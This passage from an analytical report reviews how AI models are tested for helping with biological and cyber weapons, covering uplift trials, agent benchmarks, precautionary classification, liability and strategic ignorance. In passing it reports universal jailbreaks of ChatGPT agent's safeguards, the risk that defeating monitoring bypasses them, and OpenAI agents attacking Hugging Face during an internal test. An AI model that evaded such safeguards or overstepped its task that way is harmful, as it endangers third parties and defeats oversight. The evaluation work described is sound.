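Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the team had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models averaged 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without models. The experts could not use AI, though, and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

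On one long virology task, the models made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the published paper the task was based on, and had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If having the paper explains the result, much of the models' help on other tasks may have been finding the right source. That help is real, but a search engine or a librarian can provide some of it.

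Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49%, while novices with access to models scored 25%. Someone more practised at using AI, or more willing to copy its answers, could probably have done better than these participants. About 90% of those with access gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards, but this is weaker evidence than if they had said the safeguards were easy to get past.

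The study took place entirely on computers, and Zhang and colleagues call its relevance to physical laboratories an urgent open question.

### Agents that do the work themselves

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models working as agents, without a novice user. The three tasks were to design pieces of DNA that join up correctly, write code for a laboratory robot that joins them, and design pieces that get past the checks DNA suppliers make on orders. All three could be steps towards a dangerous sequence, though the first two are also everyday laboratory work. For comparison, biologists who could program and had doctorates or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on the same kinds of task.

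| Task | Experts' average | Models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 33% | 70% to 100% |
| Getting past suppliers' checks | 22% | 39% to 78% |
| Programming the robot | 20% | 51% to 100% |

Liu and colleagues say that every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. But for the suppliers' checks, they report scores for only four of the eight models. Three others refused every time, and the last refused about nine times in ten. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they had to write a program, whereas they would normally design DNA by hand or with a dedicated tool. Some lost marks for coding errors.

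The team then ran a model's code on a real robot. An assistant sent OpenAI's o4-mini-high photographs of the equipment and any error messages, and the model corrected its code until it ran. In all three attempts the robot assembled the expected DNA, a harmless sequence from a commercial kit. The model did better here than in simulation, where it didn't always check its own work. A computer-based test can therefore understate what a model will do for someone who keeps telling it what went wrong.

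This evidence is stronger than a quiz score because the robot produced something the researchers could check. But assembling harmless DNA is one step, and a long way from growing a dangerous virus.

### The prompt they kept back

Liu and colleagues published their prompts for two of the tasks but withheld those for the task about suppliers' checks "for safety reasons". They acknowledge that publishing any evaluation of dual-use capabilities can create an attention hazard, but decided that the benefits were greater because AI companies already use the test before releasing models and it covers only capabilities "already documented in public literature".

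That last claim is hard to reconcile with their own results. They say the models scored worse on the suppliers' checks because nobody has published a method for the task. If so, this prompt needed more protection than the other two. They had also worded it to hide its purpose from the models, so publishing it might have shown people how to phrase such a request.

Withholding the prompt therefore seems right, although it prevents outsiders from repeating the test or seeing how much the wording affected the refusals. The team could share the prompt in confidence with trusted researchers. However, the paper lists how often each model refused each task, which might be more useful than the prompt to an attacker deciding which model to ask.

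### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The hands-on trial by Hong and colleagues, mentioned earlier, had 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for.

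The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these steps resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three steps. A difference of one person is no evidence that models made anyone worse at the work.

The trial is not good evidence that the models failed to help, either. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people finished than they expected. At the success rate they saw without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

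Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes a slight hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling.

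The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for one to examine. But people who used the models more were not significantly better at growing cells, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

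The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the DNA work and set separate tasks instead of one continuous project. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, do the full DNA work, run the whole project and handle a dangerous agent. Some of these obstacles might stop a novice whatever advice a model gave, but a model could be very useful for others, such as planning the project. Leaving these obstacles out of the study could therefore make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, because people will get better at using AI and developers will connect it to tools that automate laboratory work.

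### Experts playing the attacker

Red-teaming has a great advantage for the most secret subjects, such as nuclear weapons and nerve agents, because experts with the right clearance can judge a model's answers in private, without anyone having to publish a list of correct answers.

But Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, criticize these exercises for stopping as soon as the model produces something harmful. The testers rarely ask whether anyone could use it, or what a determined person could have found with a search engine. Companies then publish a short summary with few details of the method. If the experts get dangerous help, the safeguards have failed, but a failed attempt shows only that one team couldn't get such help in the time it had.

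A virologist can also correct the mistakes in a flawed plan, while a beginner would follow the plan and fail. Red-teaming by experts may therefore reveal more about what a trained scientist could gain from a model than about what a novice could. Helping trained scientists could be the greater danger, and Bengio and colleagues say that specialists still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise.

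### Why a high score does not show real harm

Participants in Zhang's and Hong's studies used many of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. In Zhang's study, the models greatly improved novices' answers on a computer, but Hong and colleagues detected no increase in how many people completed the core laboratory work. Someone who had seen only Zhang's result might have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory.

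Suppose, for example, that an attack has four independent stages and a novice has a 10% chance of getting through each one. The chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. A model that guarantees success at one stage raises this to one in 1,000. The danger is ten times greater, but the novice will still almost always fail. If the novice has no chance at one of the stages, the chance of completing the attack stays at zero even with perfect help on the other three.

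Modest help can also add up. A model that multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 at all four stages multiplies the overall chance by about 3.8, but would look fairly harmless in a test of any single stage. The stages are not independent, however, because someone who can manage the hardest stage will probably be good at the rest. Evaluations also generally test one AI tool at a time, while a real project might use several. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider it unclear whether the results overestimate or underestimate the risk.

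Vaccaro and colleagues propose a better way to choose proxy tasks. Testers would first check how well results on one harmless task predict results on another, similar one. A proxy might pass, for example, if R² were above 0.25, meaning that the first task accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the second. Testers would extend their conclusions to less similar tasks only after a proxy had passed.

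This is better than choosing a proxy just because it seems plausible. But nobody can check whether performance on harmless tasks predicts the ability to build a weapon, because nobody can measure that ability directly. Even when predicting performance on another harmless task, a proxy that barely passed would leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

### Why an old null result does not clear a new model

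*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes two small studies, published in late 2023 and early 2024, in which people with leading models did not plan biological attacks significantly better than people with a search engine. The paper warns against treating these findings as predictions about later models. In 2025 Anthropic published a trial in which, according to Bengio and colleagues, models without safeguards gave substantial help with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. The studies had different designs, so better models may explain only part of the difference in results.

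Liu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4, which Hong's participants could use, averaged 51% on programming the robot. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got full marks in all ten runs. A model that can direct a robot might also make a novice's lack of manual skill less of an obstacle, though someone would still have to buy the robot and set it up.

None of this shows that a new model would help more novices complete the laboratory work. Hong's result is evidence about the models of mid-2025, so a developer can cite it as a reason to doubt that exam scores translate directly into practical skill, but not as evidence that a later model is safe.

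The results of human trials can also be out of date by the time they are published. Hong's trial finished in August 2025, but its results appeared the following February, when the models it tested were no longer the newest. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating each new model's uplift from its scores on cheap tests, using the link between scores and uplift found in earlier trials. Developers would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose estimated uplift looked worrying.

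That would be quicker, but it assumes that the old link between scores and uplift still holds. It also works only while models score differently on the quicker tests. Two models already have perfect scores on Liu's robot task, so that test can't show whether the next model is better.

### Testing for pandemics first

Evaluators don't have time to test every way a model might help someone do harm with biology. Pannu and colleagues propose starting with capabilities that could make it possible, faster or easier to create something contagious enough to cause a pandemic in humans or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants. Poisons and germs that don't spread can kill many people, but the harm they do is limited, whereas there may be few chances to stop a pandemic once it begins. Pannu and colleagues want developers to test for these capabilities before releasing a model, while there is still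 time to add safeguards.

In their 2024 paper, Pannu and colleagues also criticise tests that ask whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning". The phrase is ambiguous, and it is hard to apply to models that design proteins or genomes instead of holding conversations. It also doesn't cover accidents, and a well-meaning scientist could use an AI design to make a virus that then escapes. They would therefore ask whether a model makes a severe outbreak more likely, regardless of anyone's intentions.

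Pannu and colleagues would also test for capabilities instead of using a list of known pathogens. For example, testers would ask whether a model can help make a virus more contagious, not whether it answers questions about anthrax. A list is easy to follow, but it can't include a pathogen that nobody has made yet, and a model that passes every item may look safer than it is. They still think lists are useful for controlling access to actual organisms.

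Putting pandemics first means giving less attention to smaller attacks that may be more likely. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to the Irish Times. Sarin doesn't spread from person to person, so a model's ability to help with such an attack would be a lower priority under this approach. Bengio and colleagues say that evaluators already give chemical risks less attention than biological ones. Putting pandemics first makes sense for expensive laboratory studies, but it wouldn't justify leaving out a cheap set of chemistry questions.

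More seriously, these capabilities are also the hardest to test safely. To learn whether a design for a more contagious virus works, someone has to make the virus, and the 2026 American policy bars federal funding for that kind of experiment. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of accidents and note that the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which would measure the same ability with less danger.

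Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that might serve as such a proxy. Researchers used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Their success shows that a model can design a whole working virus, but it doesn't show that a model could design one that infects humans or spreads between them. A failure would have been somewhat reassuring, but only until someone retrained the model on human viruses.

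## Assuming the danger is real instead of testing for it

A developer that can't find out whether its model would help someone build a weapon can still act as if it would. This is the precautionary classification mentioned earlier. Hospitals do something similar when they isolate a patient with a suspicious rash before the test results arrive. This ties up a room unnecessarily if the rash turns out to be an allergy, but it helps protect other patients if it's measles.

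A developer that chooses its safeguards as though the capability existed needs the missing test less. If the assumption is wrong, the developer wastes money and annoys its users, but it doesn't help anyone build a weapon. As the earlier calculation showed, a developer that will add safeguards anyway gains from a test mainly by learning which ones it can drop. Testers can also check whether a novice can get help with building a weapon out of the model, which is an easier question than whether the novice could build one with that help, and nobody may test the latter.

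This works only if the safeguards stop people from misusing the capability. They also have to fit the danger the developer assumed, since a filter for biology questions won't stop someone from using the model to hack. And they have to stay in force until there is evidence for removing them. Another inconclusive test isn't enough, because inconclusive tests were the reason for the assumption.

### What the developers knew

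Anthropic and OpenAI have both classified models this way. The table separates what their tests had found from what those tests had not ruled out.

| Model | What tests had found | What the developer had not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Clearly better results than its predecessor on some proxy tasks | Significant help for people with basic scientific training in making or using weapons of mass destruction |
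| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small gains over models already near the danger threshold | Meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Passes on all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of important software flaws |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores above Anthropic's warning level on two long virology tasks | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons |

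Anthropic's policy required stricter protections for any model that had reached a danger threshold or that the company had not yet found to be far enough below it, so the burden of proof for Claude Opus 4 was on showing that it was safe. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous launch to give its next most advanced model these protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, partly to gain practice with them. Anthropic still tested the model, and its *System card* (2025), which describes the tests and safeguards, lists uplift trials, expert red-teaming and virology tasks. The protections were not automatic for every new model, because Anthropic judged that a companion model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not come close to the threshold. Anthropic also had to rule out a worse danger in Opus 4 that would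 have required the next, even stricter level, so assuming the first danger did not end the testing.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. The model beat most PhD-level experts on questions about practical know-how but did worse than the median expert at correcting laboratory procedures. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, though its mistakes could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months. OpenAI's earlier models were already "on the cusp" of its High level, and the company worried that several small improvements could together push a model over that threshold.

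In one OpenAI study, participants without biosafety training took quizzes about making a toxin and a dangerous bacterium, using either ordinary search tools or ChatGPT agent. On the toxin quiz they averaged 45% without the model and 51% with it, and on the bacterium quiz 38% and 37%. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and participants used a pre-launch version of the product, apparently with its safeguards on, so the results are better evidence that the safeguards worked than that the underlying model couldn't help.

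Hacking is easier to test, but OpenAI still got no firm answer for GPT-5.3-Codex. It had concluded that severe attacks require three skills: finding serious flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It tests each with one benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that a model must pass all three benchmarks to count as High, but that passing them doesn't prove it is High. One benchmark follows scripted attack paths, another covers only web applications, and the third has no defenders who might notice the attack. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it wasn't consistent enough. The new model scored 90% on the consistency benchmark and the old one 87%, so a difference of three percentage points may have decided their classification.

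### Known weapons and new ones

By 2026 Anthropic was classifying two chemical and biological dangers separately. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

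Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

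Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports that biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4, and none rated it as highly as help from a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found that the model rarely had new ideas and sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten. But in an exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, the best team of general microbiologists, working with the model, outscored a team that included a specialist in plant disease. As before, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2 but restricted its use for dual-use biology research anyway.

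Anthropic thus treated uncertainty about Opus 4 as a reason to assume the danger, but put Mythos 5 below CB-2 despite its doubts. gentic.news, an AI news site, argues that gaps in measurement bias such verdicts towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would correct this. The wording of a threshold also matters. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic's definition of CB-2 used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now focuses on replacing specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but its description of what Mythos 5 could do for well-resourced attackers sounds closer to the old definition than to the new one. This matters less because the extra safeguards didn't depend on the verdict.

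### Whether the safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute tested ChatGPT agent's safeguards before launch and found seven universal attacks, meaning methods that reliably get past them. OpenAI fixed all seven but acknowledged that people might discover others later. It expects an attacker to need weeks or months of help from the agent, which would give OpenAI time to notice and ban the account. FAR.AI, another outside tester, warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so defeating that monitoring might be enough to get past the safeguards.

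Filters on a company's servers are also useless against someone who steals the model's weights. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so that copying such large files would take a thief longer and staff would have a chance to notice. It designed these measures mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, so they may not stop a government's spies. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's system card, criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had met its own High standard for security, and for making the standard so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

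The safeguards can also be narrower than the label. Anthropic's threshold for Opus 4 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its new filters initially covered only biological ones. Starting there was sensible, but it left the other three dangers with less protection than the label suggested. OpenAI did the opposite with ChatGPT agent. Its definition of High mentions only novices, but experts warned that the model might also help trained attackers, so OpenAI prepared for both before launch.

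### What honest users lose

Most people who ask an AI model about viruses are not planning an attack, and much of the harm from the precaution falls on them. Anthropic's Fable passes "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to The Irish Times. Users still get an answer, but they lose whatever the newer model does better. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life science benchmarks, including protein design. In the crop disease exercise, a defensive task, seven of nine participants thought they could not have done it without the model. They were only guessing, but the restrictions could keep similar help from people doing similar work.

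Safeguards need not be this broad. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sends suspicious requests to a weaker model and expects this to affect very little traffic, according to its *Cyber Safety*. Being selective is harder in biology. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's final monitor on deliberately difficult examples, about 35% of the content it flagged was acceptable, and it missed about 16% of the dangerous content. In ordinary use, the share of flags that are false alarms could be higher or lower, since most biology questions are easier to judge but very few come from attackers.

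Both companies try to reduce the burden by giving vetted users fuller access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested building on pharmaceutical companies' existing safety procedures. In 2025 Anthropic offered exemptions only to organizations that it already had a relationship with and whose legitimacy and security it had checked. These conditions suit a large drug company, but a student or a new laboratory in a poor country would presumably find them harder to meet.

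Vetting can't settle every case either. In September 2026 Scripps News reported that Anthropic had blocked several accounts whose users could have been helping to develop biological weapons. Over 30 days the company had found about 35 research efforts that worried it. The people in its five published examples were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether they meant harm. But they had evaded its regional restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their work, so blocking them is easier to defend than blocking scientists who had been open about their work.

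### An assumption can sound like a finding

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic wrote in the summary of its Mythos 5.1 card that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", but in the detailed discussion it concluded only that the model "may cross" the threshold. Readers who see only the short version will think the danger has been demonstrated.

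Someone who notices the difference may conclude that the company is exaggerating. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to launch ChatGPT agent without strong safeguards, although the company couldn't say for sure that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm. NTI's *Risky Business* called the classification a "significant step", but NTI works on biological threats and already took the danger seriously. According to the Irish Times, Stanford microbiologist David Relman said that scientists had not yet agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology. A doubtful legislator could reasonably ask why everyone should pay for protection against a danger that even the developer has not shown to exist.

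The mousepox and drug-design experiments alarmed people partly because they had concrete results. A developer that only assumes a danger is somewhat less persuasive. It can make its case a little stronger by publishing the test results it does have and saying plainly which questions they leave unanswered.

### Where the assumption protects nobody

Precautionary classification does very little for open-weight models. A developer can label one as dangerous and train it to refuse harmful requests, but people who download it can remove that training relatively easily, according to the second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The same paper estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If that holds for biology, an open-weight model about as capable as Claude Opus 4 would have appeared between August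 2025 and May 2026. Anthropic's precaution may therefore have delayed access to that level of capability without safeguards by a few months.

A developer that wants to release a model's weights but suspects a danger can filter the training data, which is currently the hardest safeguard to remove, or keep the weights private. If it does neither, it needs to test how dangerous the model could become. It therefore made sense for OpenAI to retrain a copy of gpt-oss to be harmful, as a test, before releasing the original.

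A closed model's safeguards can also fail to protect anyone if a competitor offers the same help without them, because attackers can switch models. The Irish Times cites University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in some cases to design explosive devices. One company's caution still helps if its model is clearly the most capable, but it helps less as others catch up.

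A developer also can't assume a danger is real if it hasn't imagined that danger. OpenAI designed its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex to disrupt malicious users. Five months later, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI was right to worry about hacking, but filters on customers' requests couldn't have stopped this attack. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend quick, broad screening for unknown risks before release, which can at least suggest dangers that nobody has thought of.

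### "Cannot rule out" as a permanent label

A developer could say "we cannot rule it out" once, add safeguards and never investigate again. The label does tend to persist. In August 2025 OpenAI applied it to GPT-5 in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent, and by February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology because it had done so with the other GPT-5 models. In its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant safeguards are already in place, and may skip uplift trials for models that are not among its most capable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the level of protection Anthropic chose for that model but thought its process for deciding was "breaking down".

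The label would probably have stayed in place even if both companies had been diligent, because a test that can't rule out the danger in one model won't rule it out in a more capable successor. Both companies did keep testing. OpenAI ran four biology evaluations on GPT-5.3-Codex although it had already decided to treat the model as High. Anthropic put much of its effort into CB-2, where a result could still change what it did. Anthropic also plans to drop a test of getting DNA orders past suppliers' checks, but this is hardly neglect, because it doubts that good scores mean the designs would work.

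This reply is good enough if only the developer needs the answer. Once Anthropic has protected its own model against CB-1 misuse, it gains little by finding out whether the capability is real. But a company about to release open weights would gain a lot from knowing, and so would a government deciding whether to require safeguards from everyone. Outsiders can't easily do this research on Anthropic's most capable models without its help, so the main reason for Anthropic to continue the research is that others would learn from it.

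Developers could also make the label easier to remove. In 2025 Anthropic said it might withdraw the new protections if it found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, but it didn't specify what result would be enough. A developer could specify that result when it first applies the label, and set a date for reviewing the label.

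## Avoiding tests out of self-interest

A developer that assumes the worst about its model has to pay for safeguards. It is cheaper to launch without testing the model or assuming it is dangerous. Avoiding knowledge because it would bring costs, duties or blame is called strategic ignorance. If the developer with the untested biology model ran the test and got a bad result, it might have to delay the launch, build filters, tell a regulator, and keep a document that could later be used against it in court.

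From outside, strategic ignorance looks much like three other things:

- Precaution. The developer skips the test because a leaked result would help attackers.
- Neglect. It never occurred to anyone to run the test.
- Inability. The only test that would answer the question involves making a real weapon.

Precaution and strategic ignorance differ in whom the test result could harm. A developer acting out of precaution worries that a leak would harm others, so it would run the test if the result were guaranteed never to leak. A strategically ignorant developer would still refuse unless it were guaranteed that the result could not delay its launch or be used against it in court.

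Motives are mixed, and a company can also end up ignorant of a risk without anyone choosing it. A study of nine manufacturers found that they split design work among so many departments that managers could wrongly assume somebody else had tested for safety. Something similar can happen in a heavily regulated industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, while everyone followed the formal procedures.

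### Why makers of toxic products did not test them

The study of nine manufacturers comes from *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997), the best-known account of how the law can reward ignorance. Wagner set out to explain why more than 80% of the chemicals on sale in the United States had never been studied for toxicity.

She separated two kinds of missing knowledge. Science can't answer some questions for practical or ethical reasons. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need six million rodents, half of them for comparison. Other gaps are preventable, because somebody could fill them at reasonable cost but hasn't. In AI, a missing score on a virology exam is a preventable gap, unlike the missing results of the forbidden weapon-building experiment.

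Wagner complained that American courts treated both kinds alike. Someone who developed cancer decades after exposure to a chemical had to produce scientific evidence that the chemical could cause it. If the manufacturer had done no research, such evidence usually didn't exist, because few victims could afford to produce it and government laboratories tested few chemicals each year. Wagner called this "immunity for ignorance".

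Manufacturers that tested their products faced a "penalty for knowledge", because a company that found a risk had created the evidence its victims needed. Some courts protected companies whose testing had been as good as the science of the day allowed, but others did not, and victims could usually choose where to sue. A jury might also decide that the testing had fallen slightly short, and the company would then lose its protection while victims could still use its results. Cancer tests cost 2 to 4 million dollars per chemical, and competitors selling the same chemical benefited from a reassuring result without paying for it.

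Regulation sometimes made this worse. Companies had to report worrying results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which might then demand more tests or restrict the product. A company that truthfully reported that it knew of no harm would probably face neither. Only about 17% of companies' notices for new chemicals contained any information about long-term effects.

Wagner's evidence shows that companies had an incentive to avoid testing and that there was a shortage of research, but not that the incentive caused all of the shortage. Even without any fear of lawsuits, companies would skip expensive tests that nobody required. She claimed only that the liability rules were partly responsible. Her argument applies mainly to harms that appear slowly and have many possible causes. Someone injured by an exploding product doesn't need a laboratory study to show what caused the injury.

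AI misuse falls somewhere in between. A cyberattack does its damage at once, but *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that someone whose bank details are stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model.

### What counts as knowing

Under the law of negligence, people who fail to take reasonable care must pay for the harm they cause others. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that AI companies in the United States already have a duty to take reasonable care, though courts have barely begun to work out what it requires. Courts give a lot of weight to what others in an industry do, so a company that skips a test all its competitors run has a weak defense if it is sued for negligence.

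But a company can't excuse itself just by showing that nobody else runs the test either. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo lost without one. An AI developer that skipped a cheap test for a very serious danger could face the same argument.

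Saying it didn't know its model was dangerous may not help the developer. Courts often ask what a company should have known, meaning what a reasonable company in its position would have found out. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge. The developer in our example would have trouble claiming to be surprised, since each of its models had been better at biology than the last. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, warnings of serious misuse from many experts and AI companies also make it easier to argue that the misuse was foreseeable.

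Wilful blindness is a more serious accusation than negligence. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him that it was a copy. The US Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known about the patent. The court held that to be wilfully blind, a person must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A chief executive who was told that a model could probably help terrorists, and cancelled the test so that nobody could prove it, might meet that standard. A developer that never got around to testing would not, though it might be negligent.

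The outcome of such cases often depends on internal documents, because they show what people believed at the time. An email that reads, "This one probably gets a beginner past the hard part, so let's not test until after launch," would hurt the company more than a bad test result, because it would prove that staff suspected the danger and avoided testing for it. A nervous lawyer might therefore advise staff not to write down their worries. The company would then have neither the test nor any record that someone had thought it necessary.

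Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss two hypothetical cases that show how the law can push a developer in opposite directions. In one, a company releases a model without carefully checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a destructive computer worm. In the other, researchers testing a model get it to write a worm, which escapes from the test environment. The company could plausibly be liable in both cases. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the second case is no longer far-fetched.

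A developer can be held liable for skipping tests only if a victim can show that the model contributed to the harm and that a reasonable developer would have tested it and acted on the result. If a developer expects victims to be unable to show that the model contributed, the risk of a lawsuit gives it little reason to test.

### What strict liability would change

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The victim doesn't have to show that the company should have run a test, so in theory the company may as well find out how dangerous its product is and reduce the danger where that is worthwhile. Wagner objected that this reasoning assumes victims can get evidence of what caused their injury from somewhere other than the company.

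The invented figures from the earlier calculation show how much this matters. The model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case it will do 1,000 units of harm. Safeguards cost 50 and prevent half the harm, and a test costs 5. This example leaves out leaks and accidents and assumes that the developer cares only about its own costs. If the developer has a positive test result on file, victims can prove the model's role in 90% of cases. The table shows the developer's expected costs under strict liability.

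| What the developer does | Victims can prove 5% of cases without a test | Victims can prove 90% of cases without a test |
|---|---|---|
| Launches without testing or safeguards | 10 | 180 |
| Adds safeguards without testing | 55 | 140 |
| Tests, and adds safeguards if the result is bad | 105 | 105 |

Under strict liability, testing is the cheapest choice when harm is easy to trace, but by far the most expensive when harm is hard to trace. Strict liability alone may therefore not prevent strategic ignorance, and could even encourage it. Courts could change this by presuming that a model contributed to the harm if its developer had skipped a reasonable test. Records of how people used the model would also help, but nobody can collect these for copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

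Such a change might achieve little in practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that American courts are reluctant to class more activities as dangerous enough for strict liability. Courts also can't make a company pay more than it has, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest catastrophes.

### Biological models that nobody assessed

In early 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford and several other universities complained in *Science* that developers often release new biological AI models "without conducting basic safety assessments". They argued that such assessments would be standard elsewhere in the life sciences, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). They worried mainly about specialised models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, and less about ordinary versions of ChatGPT or Claude.

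There is a count to support them. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024.

| Practice | Share of models for which it is documented |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment before release, such as consulting biosecurity experts | 2.5% |
| A test of whether the model can do something dangerous | 2.3% |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% |
| Any safeguard, leaving out leading general-purpose language models | 1.4% |

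The first row represents about 30 models. Leading language models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 make up 60% of those, which leaves only about a dozen specialised models with a documented assessment. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov) reported an earlier count, which found safeguards on fewer than 3% of over 360 models. The two counts used different definitions and selections of models, so they can't establish a trend, but neither suggests that safeguards are common.

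These percentages may overstate the problem. Nearly half of the models design proteins or small molecules, often for medicines, and many of the 1,196 may pose so little danger that assessing them would take five minutes. It would be more useful to know how many of the models that predict the properties of pathogens were assessed. Epoch AI also used a language model to extract most of the information from published papers. Its staff checked every safeguard the model found, but could easily have missed others, and scientists may have discussed the risks without saying so in print.

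But it still takes a quick assessment to tell the harmless models from the others. Wagner made the same point about crayons and hair dye, which are probably low-risk but can't be sorted from riskier products without some preliminary testing.

These developers' failure to test their models is mostly neglect, and it would be unfair to conclude that they are avoiding the truth. Universities build most of the models, and a small academic team has much less reason than a chemical manufacturer to fear a ruinous lawsuit. Jassi Pannu, an author of the *Science* article, told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous, so some leading developers make their "best guess" and leave out data on viruses. A team that has a paper to publish, but no guidance and no reviewer asking about misuse, will probably not think of assessing its model. Self-interest could also play a part,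 since a bad result might stop a team from sharing its model, but nobody has shown that it does.

### OpenAI and persuasion

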